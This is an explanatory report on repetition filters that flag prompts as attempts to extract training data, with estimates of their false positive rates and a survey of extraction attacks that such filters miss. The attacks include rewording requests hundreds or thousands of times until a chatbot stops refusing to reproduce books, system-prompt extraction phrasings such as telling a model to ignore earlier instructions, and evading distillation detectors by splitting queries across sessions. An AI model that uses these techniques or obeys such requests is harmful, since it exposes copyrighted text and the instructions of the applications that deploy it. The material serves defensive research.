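Several complaints involve scraped (automatically collected) web pages. In *Repetitive prompt error 400*, a developer began getting the error while extracting information from such pages. Benjaminh, in *Multiple error runs*, got the same message from GPT Scraper, a tool that sends web pages to OpenAI's models. Every run failed after 55 results, and three other prompts made no difference. The tool's maker found that one page had several images stored as raw data in its code, and this data made up most of the prompt. The maker changed the tool to skip such pages and explained how to strip out the images so the model could process the rest.

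Speech transcripts can fail too. A developer in *openAI API Error* found that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, repeated single letters and "USB-C" when the audio signal was weak. A request to summarise the transcript then produced the error. Another participant explained that silence makes Whisper loop, and suggested removing silent sections before sending the audio. In *Getting a repetitive pattern error*, lynae described a voice-notes workflow that stopped with the same message. Uploading the file again, renaming it and switching computers did not help. A looping transcript would explain this, but nobody posted the text that failed.

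Other developers found the cause in ordinary documents. One was processing files users had submitted, some of which contained large amounts of white space. Another, in *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, had been sending long texts to the model in chunks. That developer saw the error only once and solved the problem by deleting a repeated word.

Documents that a search tool adds to the prompt can make false positives unpredictable. In Yadav's insurance case, the filter rejected the word "medical" and a full sentence about medical insurance for employees in Australia but accepted "Do we offer any medical insurance policy", presumably because different wordings fetched different documents.

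A developer in *Hello, i'm using "npx create-llama" to* had a similar problem with a chatbot that answered from about 1,000 text files. Even "hello" produced the error, although the chatbot worked with only one or two files. When the developer added files gradually, the errors began after about 800 files in one test and 900 in another. Someone helping pointed out that the software adds passages from the files to each prompt, so the repetition could have come from the files. The developer had doubted this because the error message located the repetition in the prompt.

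Repetition in a model's answer can block more than one message. In *Issue with Error 400 "Repetitive Patterns" Triggered by Message History*, the 200 copies of "hello" stayed in the history, so the conversation stayed blocked whatever the user typed next. Models can also repeat themselves without being asked. According to angusma, in *Gemini 2.5 Flash generates repetitive text*, Google's model sometimes repeated the same text until it reached its length limit. An application that kept such an answer in its history would send all the repeated text back with the next message.

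In nearly all of these cases, the repetition came from data the user had not written. The error message did not include its location, and the words "your prompt" led people to look in the wrong place. Two developers, in separate threads, thought the filter was triggered by many similar requests, and one considered waiting longer between requests. The developer with the white space found it only after using a monitoring tool to see what the application had sent. Another called the error misleading after tracing it to bad data in the prompt.

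### A rough estimate from one batch job

Complaints alone can't establish a false positive rate, because they don't show how many harmless prompts passed. In *Error Code 400 for Repetitive Prompt Patterns*, one developer did report a total of about 100,000 inputs, sent in files of 10,000 to OpenAI's batch service, which processes requests in bulk. Two of the ten files failed.

If a single input that triggers the filter makes a whole file fail, and such inputs are spread at random, then a file of 10,000 inputs passes with probability (1 − r)^10,000, where r is the share of inputs that trigger the filter. Eight of the ten files passed, and a pass probability of 0.8 implies that r is about 0.0022%, or one input in 45,000. On these assumptions, two or three inputs triggered the filter and held up two files containing 20,000 inputs.

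Ten files are a small sample, so the 95% range for r is wide, from about one in 400,000 to one in 12,000. The estimate is probably too high for typical users, since people whose jobs run smoothly have no reason to post. The developer also did not describe the text in the files, so we don't know what kind of text the estimate is based on.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false flags than true ones. The share of flagged prompts that are real extraction attempts is called precision, and it depends on how common attempts are:

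precision = b·d ÷ (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

- b is the base rate, the share of all prompts that are extraction attempts.
- d is the detection rate, the share of attempts that the detector flags.
- f is the false positive rate.

Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts, of which one in a million is an extraction attempt, and its detector catches 99% of attempts with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The detector flags about 10 attempts and 10,000 harmless prompts, so its precision is about 0.1%. No provider appears to have published the real values, so the next table shows the precision for a range of base rates and false positive rates, with the detection rate kept at 99%.

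| Base rate | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives | 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

About half of all flags are correct when the false positive rate roughly equals the base rate of extraction attempts. If one prompt in a million is an attempt, the detector must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless prompt in a million for half of its flags to be correct.

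A provider can reduce false positives by raising the detector's threshold, for example by allowing more copies of a token before the detector flags a prompt. This also lets more extraction attempts through. The following figures are again made up, and are for 10 million prompts, 10 of which are extraction attempts.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Attempts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
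|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.1% | About 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Medium | 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 0.001% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |

The high threshold misses three more attempts than the low one but flags 9,900 fewer harmless prompts. In practice, it could miss many more attempts if attackers know the threshold, because they can keep their repetitions just below it.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records and has two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software detects every trace, only 66% of its alarms are correct when it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, and about 2% when it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000. The detection rate matters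 much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70%, with 1 in 100,000 harmless records still flagged, reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%.

Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the people who respond to them. There were no experiments on this in computer security, but research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most lose all faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. For the illustrative detector with a precision of 0.1%, 99.9% of alerts are false.

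Real attempts are unlikely to arrive at a steady rate. The ChatGPT study analysed more than 15,000 divergent answers, so a serious extraction effort can involve thousands of prompts. If one person sent 10,000 such prompts to the service in a day, the base rate would rise to one in 1,000 and the original detector's precision to about 50%. Counting flags by account could help a provider identify an attacker. But harmless flags also cluster, because a blocked conversation produces another flag with each message and a job that processes scraped pages may produce hundreds.

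### How often ordinary text contains long repetition

The best available measurements of repetition in real text come from developers who remove it from training data. Many of them use rules from *Scaling Language Models* (Rae and colleagues, 2021), which describes the training of a model called Gopher. Rae and colleagues noticed that web pages with excessive repetition were often uninformative, so they limited how much of a page could be duplicate content. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) adopted these rules in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* and attributed the repetition to crawling errors and low-quality sources. They also found many machine-made spam pages that consisted mainly of keyword lists, standard phrases or strings of special characters.

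The closest measurement to a repeated-token filter comes from *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024). One of its rules removes any document in which a token or sequence of tokens repeats more than 100 times, presumably in a row, since almost any long article contains "the" more than 100 times. The rule caught 0.003% of the characters in Dolma's web data. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, copied most of Dolma's quality rules but left this one out because it made so little difference.

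Rules that measure the total share of repeated text remove much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives a breakdown for a collection of 252.6 billion web documents. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect of a limit on duplicated lines. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) gives figures for duplicated lines and paragraphs.

| Web data | Rule | Removed |
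|---|---|---|
| Dolma | A token or sequence repeats more than 100 times | 0.003% of characters |
| Dolma | Any of Gopher's rules, including those on length and symbols | 15.23% of characters |
| Olmo 3 | Large amounts of repetition within a document | 12.53% of documents |
| FineWeb | At least 10% of characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% of tokens |
| Blu-WERP | Duplicated lines above a limit of 0.3 | 6.74% of tokens |
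| Blu-WERP | Duplicated paragraphs above a limit of 0.3 | 5.99% of tokens |

The figure for Olmo 3 understates how common repetition was. If the developers applied their filters in the order they list them, earlier filters had already removed 162 billion documents, so the repetition rule removed about 36% of the documents that reached it.

A prompt detector that applied limits like these to the total share of repeated text would flag a large fraction of pasted web pages, while one that looked for more than 100 consecutive repeats would flag very few. With a false positive rate of 0.003%, the illustrative service would wrongly flag about 300 of its 10 million prompts and have a precision of about 3%. This rate is close to the 0.0022% estimated from the batch job, but that may be a coincidence, because one figure is based on characters in web pages and the other on one developer's inputs.

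Shorter runs are more common. In C4, another large collection of web text, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted 9 million occurrences of ten question marks in a row, 7.2 million of ten full stops and 4.4 million of ten hyphens. The number of separate runs may be much lower, because a line of 200 hyphens contains 191 overlapping groups of ten. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports removing every document in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times, because such documents often coincided with sudden instability in training. A prompt detector would use almost exactly this kind of rule, but the paper does not report what share of documents the rule removed.

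Rates of long repetition measured in training data may not apply to prompts. Most people type short questions with none, which would lower the rate. But developers send models spreadsheets, logs and unprocessed web code, which training datasets often leave out. Dolma's code collection, for instance, excludes CSV spreadsheet files, an obvious source of empty cells.

Public chat logs would be a better guide to what people type. Nobody seems to have published how often prompts in these logs contain long runs of repeated tokens, but anyone could count them in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. If a detector flagged none of a million harmless prompts, its true false positive rate on similar traffic would very probably be below three in a million. But chat logs would miss most of the automated jobs that led to the developers' complaints.

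### How often other prompt classifiers block harmless text

False positive rates are better measured for prompt injection classifiers, which detect text that tries to override a model's instructions. Those rates can't be used to estimate a repetition filter's, but they show how much a false positive rate can vary with the text a service receives.

Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven classifiers in *PIDS-Bench*, including three they had trained themselves. Their best one scored 0.988 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned security, instructions or related subjects, and 48% of 600 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks. Mislabelled prompts can't explain this, since two people who checked a sample of 200 disagreed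 about whether a prompt was harmless in only one case.

These stress tests do not estimate the false positive rate in normal traffic, but they show that adjusting the threshold may not help. The classifier scored most of the wrongly flagged prompts above 0.9 out of 1, as if they were obvious attacks. With F1 kept at 0.95 or higher, its lowest false positive rate on the 872 prompts averaged about 23%. A repetition score has the same problem with a row of empty spreadsheet cells, which is harmless but highly repetitive.

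The false positive rate can vary widely between subjects even at the same threshold. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies in the same study flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts and 25% of 250 harmless legal texts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which presents Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, reports false positive rates of 1.5% on one set of chemistry questions and 26% on a harder set.

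A single word can cause a false positive. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. A classifier called Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while two other classifiers flagged none. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that a model trained with a defence called StruQ refused about 70% of harmless samples with trigger words. One was documentation on how to "ignore" white space when comparing files. The test had only 61 samples, but *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also found that adding a single trigger word to harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%.

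The closest parallel to a repetition filter is a simple keyword rule that Shire and Kim tested for comparison. On their ordinary test data, the rule caught only 3.5% of attacks but flagged no harmless prompts. It flagged 23% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks or discussed security. A repetition rule could similarly produce almost no false positives in a chat app but many in a service that processes transcripts or spreadsheets. A provider would need to measure the false positive rate separately for each kind of customer.

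Documents that an application fetches also raise the risk of false positives, because one question can bring in a lot of text. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combined set of defences interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrievals, mostly when a document contained language that looked like instructions. If these errors were independent, an AI agent that made five searches for a task would run into at least one about 25% of the time. *PIShield* (2025) found extremely high false positive rates for several detectors on long harmless inputs. A rule that flags a prompt for a single long run of repeated tokens also has more chances to go wrong as the prompt gets longer.

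When attacks are rare, even a modest error rate can produce far more false flags than true ones. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that PromptGuard, a popular classifier, caught 22.8% of attacks at its default setting and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless data, a rate the paper describes as too high for practical use. If one prompt in a million were an attack, a classifier with those rates would correctly flag about two of every 10 million prompts and wrongly flag about 300,000.

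### Rejecting, shortening, logging and reviewing

Checking for repetition is cheap. The repetition rule took 31% of the processing time in *Olmo 3*'s $11,300 filtering job, or about $3,500 worth, and covered at least 90 billion documents if the filters ran in the order listed. Most of the harm from a false flag comes from the provider's response to it.

| Response | Effect on a harmless prompt | Effect on an extraction attempt |
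|---|---|---|
| Reject the prompt | The user gets no answer, and an automated job may stop | The model never receives the prompt |
| Shorten the repetition | The user gets an answer based on altered text | The model receives only a short run |
| Log the flag | The user gets a normal answer | The attempt goes ahead but leaves a record |
| Have a person review it | The user gets a normal answer, but a stranger reads the prompt | The attempt goes ahead, and the provider may act later |

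#### Rejecting the prompt

Rejecting a flagged prompt gives the strongest protection but does the most harm when the flag is wrong. As Shire and Kim point out, a user can sometimes get past a model's own refusal by rephrasing the request, but a prompt blocked by a separate filter never reaches the model. Rephrasing is even less likely to help if the repetition is in a file or an earlier answer.

Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on precision and on how often attempts succeed. Let p be the precision, s the chance that a flagged attempt would have leaked training data, H the harm from a leak and C the cost of rejecting a harmless prompt. Rejection does more good than harm if

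p × s × H > (1 − p) × C

If a model leaks in one attempt out of 500, as Llama 2 70B did when asked to repeat a token, a filter with a precision of 0.1% is justified only if a leak is at least about 500,000 times as harmful as a false rejection. If one attempt in ten leaked, which is closer to ChatGPT's behaviour in 2023, a leak would only have to be about 10,000 times as harmful. A filter that was easy to justify for ChatGPT then may therefore be hard to justify for a model that rarely leaks.

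A better error message would make false rejections easier to fix. A detector that finds a long run also finds where it starts, so the provider could return the position and the repeated text with almost no extra work. The application could then remove the faulty passage, or drop the one message that was blocking a conversation. Attackers would learn a little more about the filter, but they can already find its limits by trial and error, as a forum user did with repeated greetings.

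#### Shortening the repetition

The provider could instead cut a run of 5,000 repeated tokens to 20 and pass the rest of the prompt to the model. Developers did something similar by hand when they deleted a repeated word or removed image data, and their prompts would probably have worked if the service had done this automatically. Shortening also removes the long run that is thought to cause divergence, but it does not stop a short request to repeat a word forever.

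Removing repeated tokens from a prompt can affect the answer. Removing extra white space rarely matters in prose, but it can break Python code, where indentation has meaning. Deleting empty cells can move the remaining values in a spreadsheet row into the wrong columns. A user who doesn't know about the change may trust a wrong answer, which can be worse than getting an error. The provider can reduce this risk by replacing the removed text with a note such as "50 empty cells" and telling the user about the change. Even when the exact count matters, little would usually be lost, because models count long runs poorly anyway.

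#### Logging and review

Logging a flagged prompt does not change the answer, so a false positive does the user almost no harm beyond some loss of privacy if the provider stores the prompt. Logging does not prevent a leak and is mainly useful for finding accounts that send many suspicious prompts over time.

Having people review every flag is much more expensive. At one minute each, the 10,000 false flags in the illustration would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour days, and the reviewers would find only about 10 real attempts. They would also find them too late to stop a leak, unless the service held back each flagged answer until someone had read the prompt.

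*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. A provider could similarly review an account only if flags continue after the first few. It could also check the model's answer for training text whenever a prompt is flagged, so that a harmless user would usually notice at most a short delay.

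## Extraction attempts without repeated tokens

A repetition filter misses any extraction attempt whose prompt contains no long repetition, however low the provider sets its threshold. Some non-repeating inputs bring a model to the same internal state as a long run of repeated tokens, but an attacker may not need that state. An ordinary sentence, the opening of a novel or even an empty prompt can make some models print long passages of training data.

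### Ordinary, empty and one-word prompts

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measures memorisation propensity, which is how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. The paper compares this with capability, which is how much a model reproduces when a tester supplies the true beginnings of training documents.

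The study needed models whose developers had published all the training data, and it used three base models:

- **Comma** has seven billion parameters and trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text.
- **DFM Decoder** is Comma after further training on a mixture of two-thirds Danish text, from a collection called Dynaword, and one-third Common Pile.
- **OLMo 3 32B** comes from a different developer and trained on Dolma 3, which consists mostly of web pages.

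DFM Decoder trained on two collections, so the results cover four pairs of model and collection. For each pair, the researchers tried five kinds of prompt:

- **Empty:** only the marker that starts every document.
- **One word:** the same marker followed by a very common word, such as "The".
- **Generic:** everyday sentences written by volunteers for a public collection.
- **Specific:** sentences from sources the model had not trained on but that resemble its training data, such as newer Wikipedia articles.
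- **Prefix:** the first 50 tokens of a training document.

The researchers removed every generic or specific sentence that appeared whole in the training data, so that these prompts could not accidentally work as prefixes. For Dolma 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. Each model wrote 10,000 answers of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt, with ten answers per prompt when a prompt was used. A program searched the full training data for every answer. The ranges in the table cover the four pairs.

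| Prompt | Answers with a 50-token match | Prompts with a match in at least one of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generic sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Specific sentence | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| True prefix | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |

A repetition filter would pass nearly all of these prompts. Even among everyday sentences, at least 3% produced a long copy within ten tries.

Retrying a prefix helps less than the match rates for single answers suggest. If each answer had an independent 9% chance of a match, 61% of prefixes would produce one within ten tries, but the highest rate in the study was 35.9%. The matches must therefore be concentrated in a minority of prefixes that repeatedly produce training text.

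Given a prefix, the models produced its true 50-token continuation in only 1.0–2.2% of answers. Most long matches came from other documents, so an auditor who checks only for the expected continuation would miss most of the copied text.

Barmina and colleagues found that empty prompts and single words often produced about as much training text as true prefixes. They based this mainly on near-verbatim recall, which measures overlap but tolerates small differences. By this measure, empty prompts matched or exceeded prefixes in three of the four pairs, although the difference was statistically significant only for OLMo 3. The results for 50-token matches varied more.

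| Model and training data | Empty prompt | One common word | True prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | About 18% | 10.9% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9% | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11% | – | About 10% |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 41.4% | – | 9.0% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's propensity score:

propensity score = rate without elicitation ÷ (rate without elicitation + rate with true prefixes)

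A score of 0.5 means that the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3 with an empty prompt, the score is 41.4 ÷ (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. Generic and specific sentences score between 0.04 and 0.22. DFM Decoder's rate on Common Pile is low because, with no prompt to set the language, it mostly wrote Danish.

Most of the text from empty prompts was harmless. The researchers examined 100 matching answers for each model and kind of prompt. With an empty prompt, 72 of OLMo 3's answers were code or coding exercises, and about half of Comma's were software licences and code. DFM Decoder tended to reproduce formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. Such text occurs many times in the training data, which makes it easy to memorise. But Comma also produced long passages that occur only once in its training data, in 6.6% of answers to empty prompts and 5.1% of answers to prefixes.

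OLMo 3's high rate with an empty prompt fits the idea that a diverging model leaks because it begins a new document, but the study did not test repetition.

The results may not apply to chatbots. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models and warn that chat training could raise or lower the rates. Chat software also puts messages in a fixed format, so users can't normally send a truly empty prompt.

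### Long passages from books

Chat products can also reproduce long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers sent many slightly altered versions of the request until one worked. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

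| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book reproduced almost word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models by risk. *Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% of the text or less. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training. The Decoder reports that none of the models could continue even its opening, which is good evidence that they reproduced the other passages from memory.

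Each prompt was a short instruction with a sentence or two of a novel, so it contained no repetition for a filter to detect. A provider could more easily notice the hundreds or thousands of altered requests, but only if it compared an account's prompts with one another. Extraction from Gemini and Grok did not require these altered requests.

After fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, a model can reproduce long passages of a book even when the prompt contains none of its text. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of other books and collected 100 answers to each. The models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books and copied more than 460 words in a row. Before fine-tuning,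 GPT-4o copied at most 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books.

The percentages for whole books make the copying look more extensive than it is, because they count every run of at least five matching words. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on other authors, 77% of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% was in runs of more than 50. The models reproduced much longer passages from a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words. That length, roughly 65 tokens, is well above the usual standard for extraction.

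Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while computer-generated stories had little effect. The models had evidently memorised the test books in pre-training, and fine-tuning on real literature made that text accessible. A provider inspecting the prompts would see only plot summaries, and the fine-tuning data might contain only Woolf's novels.

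### Near-copies

Exact matching misses near-copies, and recent work estimates how many. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave models 50 tokens of a known text and estimated the probability that the next 50 would be correct or nearly so:

near-verbatim probability = the sum of q(y | p) over every continuation y within five edits of the true text

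Here q(y | p) is the probability of continuation y after prompt p, and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Too many continuations qualify as near-copies to check them all, so the researchers kept only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and added up the probabilities of the near-copies the search found. The result is a lower bound because the search can miss near-copies but cannot include false ones.

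One of their examples is the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* that calls Tom and Daisy careless people. Given its beginning, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of completing the passage exactly. It had a slightly higher chance, 14.8%, of producing a version that ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The exact copy and the near-copies that the search found had a combined probability of about 72%.

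Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1%. Of 10,000 passages sampled from Wikipedia, 1.42% were extractable exactly from OLMo 2 32B, and 2.57% were extractable when near-copies counted. The usual test, an exact match under greedy decoding, found 0.61%. For Llama 2 70B, counting near-copies raised the number of extractable passages from *The Great Gatsby* by 1,606, to 4,324. Many of these near-copies differed from the original by as little as a space beside a dash.

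At a probability of 0.1%, an attacker would need about 1,000 tries on average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (2025) similarly notes that it can take thousands of runs of one prompt to obtain an exact copy of a particular 50-token passage. Such results are evidence of memorisation, but they do not show that ordinary users are likely to see the text. A provider could also notice an attacker sending the same prompt thousands of times.

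### Requests for a hidden system prompt

The wording of a request often shows that it is an attempt to extract an application's system prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the common forms. Some requests tell the model to print its instructions or to ignore earlier ones. Others ask it to complete an unfinished sentence with the hidden text, or to keep repeating a sentence that must include that text. The sign in these last two forms is the instruction to complete or repeat text, rather than a run of repeated tokens in the prompt.

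#### Checking one query

AdvGuard, a detector by Nayan and colleagues, first scores each query separately. A small language model fine-tuned on examples of these attacks gives the query a risk score between 0 and 1, and AdvGuard blocks any query that scores above 0.8. The researchers tested this stage on five collections of attack prompts, each mixed with nine times as many harmless prompts. It caught 95% to 99.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

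It did much worse when the harmless queries came from real conversations and the attacks included series of related questions, catching only 69% of attack queries. Its false positive rates on three collections of conversations were 1.9%, 11.5% and 18.3%. A question about an assistant's guidelines, followed by a request for their precise wording, could come from an attacker or a careful customer, and neither message is enough to tell which.

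#### Checking a series of queries

AdvGuard's other stages therefore look for a user who keeps rewording the same request:

1. AdvGuard turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. It finds the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The threshold comes from the similarities among 10,000 harmless queries.
3. It adds up the similarities of all the links in each connected group of queries.
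4. A statistical test picks out groups with an unusually high total.
5. A small neural network examines how the links in those groups are arranged and decides whether to block the session.

For example, 30 versions of one request form 29 links. If the average similarity is 0.8, the group's total is 23.2, while a pair of loosely related questions might total 0.6. But someone who asks for 30 revisions of an essay could also reach a high total, so AdvGuard needs the final step. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the neural network reduced false positives from 6.7% to 3.2% without missing any attacks.

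| AdvGuard test | Attack queries caught | Harmless queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One query at a time, separate prompts | 95–99.7% | 0–1.2% |
| One query at a time, conversations | 69% | 1.9–18.3% |
| All stages, separate prompts | 91.1–100% | 0–3.4% |
| All stages, conversations | 100% | 1.3–3.4% |

Nayan and colleagues also let two automated attacks adapt to AdvGuard's refusals. These attacks recovered the exact system prompt in 73–95% of cases without a defence, depending on the attack and the model, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard.

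These false positive rates would be a problem in normal traffic, where attacks are much rarer than in the tests with separate prompts (one query in ten). If one query in 10,000 were an attack, a false positive rate of 3.4% would make more than 99% of flags false.

The stages that compare queries also start late, because AdvGuard examines a group only once it contains at least 30 queries. Until then, detection depends entirely on the score for single queries. The tests exclude attackers who split their questions among several accounts or unconnected sessions.

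### Copying a model through its answers

Each query in an attempt to copy a model can be an ordinary question, so a detector has to look at the whole series.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proposes a defence that gives every query a suspicion score but never blocks any. When the score passes 0.6, the service adds a mention of an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to its answer. An attacker whose software picks new questions from the names in earlier answers then uses up queries on topics that are of little use to the attacker's copy of the model. Security researchers call this kind of decoy a honeypot.

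#### The suspicion score

With the paper's weights, the score is

score = 0.20 + 0.15·L + 0.15·K + min(0.35, 0.7·n / B)

- 0.20 is a fixed starting value for every query.
- L is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens, and 0 if it is shorter.
- K is 1 if the query contains a word associated with extraction, such as "define", "explain" or "which", and 0 otherwise.
- n is the number of queries in the session so far.
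- B is the number of queries the attacker can afford, 500 in the main tests. The last term grows with each query and stops at 0.35.

The next table works through the formula for a session in which every query is of the same type.

| Type of query | Score at query 1 | Score at query 100 | Highest score | First query above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no listed word | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.55 | Never |
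| Long or with a listed word | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 179th |
| Long and with a listed word | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 72nd |

The score counts queries but has no term that compares them, so it would treat 500 versions of one question the same as 500 unrelated questions. The other features it measures are common in harmless use, since many ordinary questions have eight tokens and contain "which" or "explain". Dai and Dong report that none of 8,242 harmless test questions scored above 0.6, and that a harmless session of 50 queries can reach at most 0.57. But by the same formula, a student who asked 100 long questions containing "explain" would reach 0.64. A provider also can't know an attacker's budget, so it would have to guess B.

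The reported results don't fit the printed formula. In the main experiment, the score passed 0.6 at about the fifth query, but with the printed weights it can't pass 0.6 before the 72nd. The paper also reports an average score of 0.86 for attackers, above the formula's maximum of 0.85. The experiments probably used different weights or a different rule, so the measured effects can't be attributed to the printed formula.

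#### Splitting queries across sessions

The count of queries resets with each session, so an attacker can easily keep the score down by starting new ones. Dai and Dong tested this with a fixed total of 500 queries, which the attacker had also rewritten to look less suspicious. They measured agreement, the share of medical exam questions on which the copy gave the same answer as the original. Without the defence, agreement was 62.3%.

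| Sessions | Queries in each | Reduction in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 5.6 points |
| 2 | 250 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 100 | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 25 | 1.1 points |

The reduction with 20 sessions is within the 1.4-point margin of error, so the defence may have had no effect. Sending ordinary-looking questions evaded the defence about as well as using 20 sessions. These questions activated the decoys only 15% of the time and left agreement 0.9 points lower, which is also within the margin of error. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across all of an account's sessions, but have not tested this.

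#### Templates repeated across accounts

Even a score for each account could miss a large operation spread across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms do not allow competitors to do it with Claude. The three campaigns generated more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

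Anthropic says the pattern across prompts distinguished the campaigns from normal use. Its example prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning, which any business might want. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability. The variations share a template but differ in their details.

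Anthropic examined account activity as well as wording. In DeepSeek's case, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic also used internet addresses and other data attached to the requests to link each campaign to a company. This evidence matters because a rule based only on repeated wording would flag many honest customers who reuse templates. An application that summarises medical letters, for instance, may send the same instruction with every letter.

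The operators also tried to hide the pattern. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with unrelated ones from other customers. Anthropic has built classifiers for this kind of traffic but has not published their detection or false positive rates. Anthropic is also accusing competitors, and outsiders can't check its claims without the underlying traffic.

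### Repeated tokens, instructions and templates

Repetition can be a sign of all three kinds of extraction, but a detector has to look for a different repeated unit in each.

| Target | What repeats | Where it shows | Attempts without this sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A token or short phrase | One prompt | Book openings, plot summaries, empty prompts |
| System prompt | An instruction to repeat or complete hidden text, often reworded | One prompt or a session | A few questions that each look harmless |
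| The model's abilities | A template with new details each time | Many prompts, often from many accounts | Varied questions that resemble normal use |

A provider can measure repeated templates across prompts with some of the same arithmetic it uses for repeated tokens. Suppose 1,000 prompts each consist of the same 60-token template and 40 tokens of new text. The share of repeated 4-grams could be zero within each prompt but would be about 59% across all 1,000. Rewording the template would lower that figure, which is why AdvGuard compares meanings instead of exact words. Nayan and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help detect model copying, though an attacker with thousands of accounts would defeat any version that analyzes one session at a time.

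Comparing requests could also expose some attempts to extract training data, such as the 258 altered requests to Claude or thousands of runs of one prefix. To compare them, the provider must keep users' prompts, or at least a record of their content, and decide which accounts belong together. This would do little against the plain requests that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, because they repeated only a request to continue the text, which novelists who use a chatbot as a writing aid also send often.

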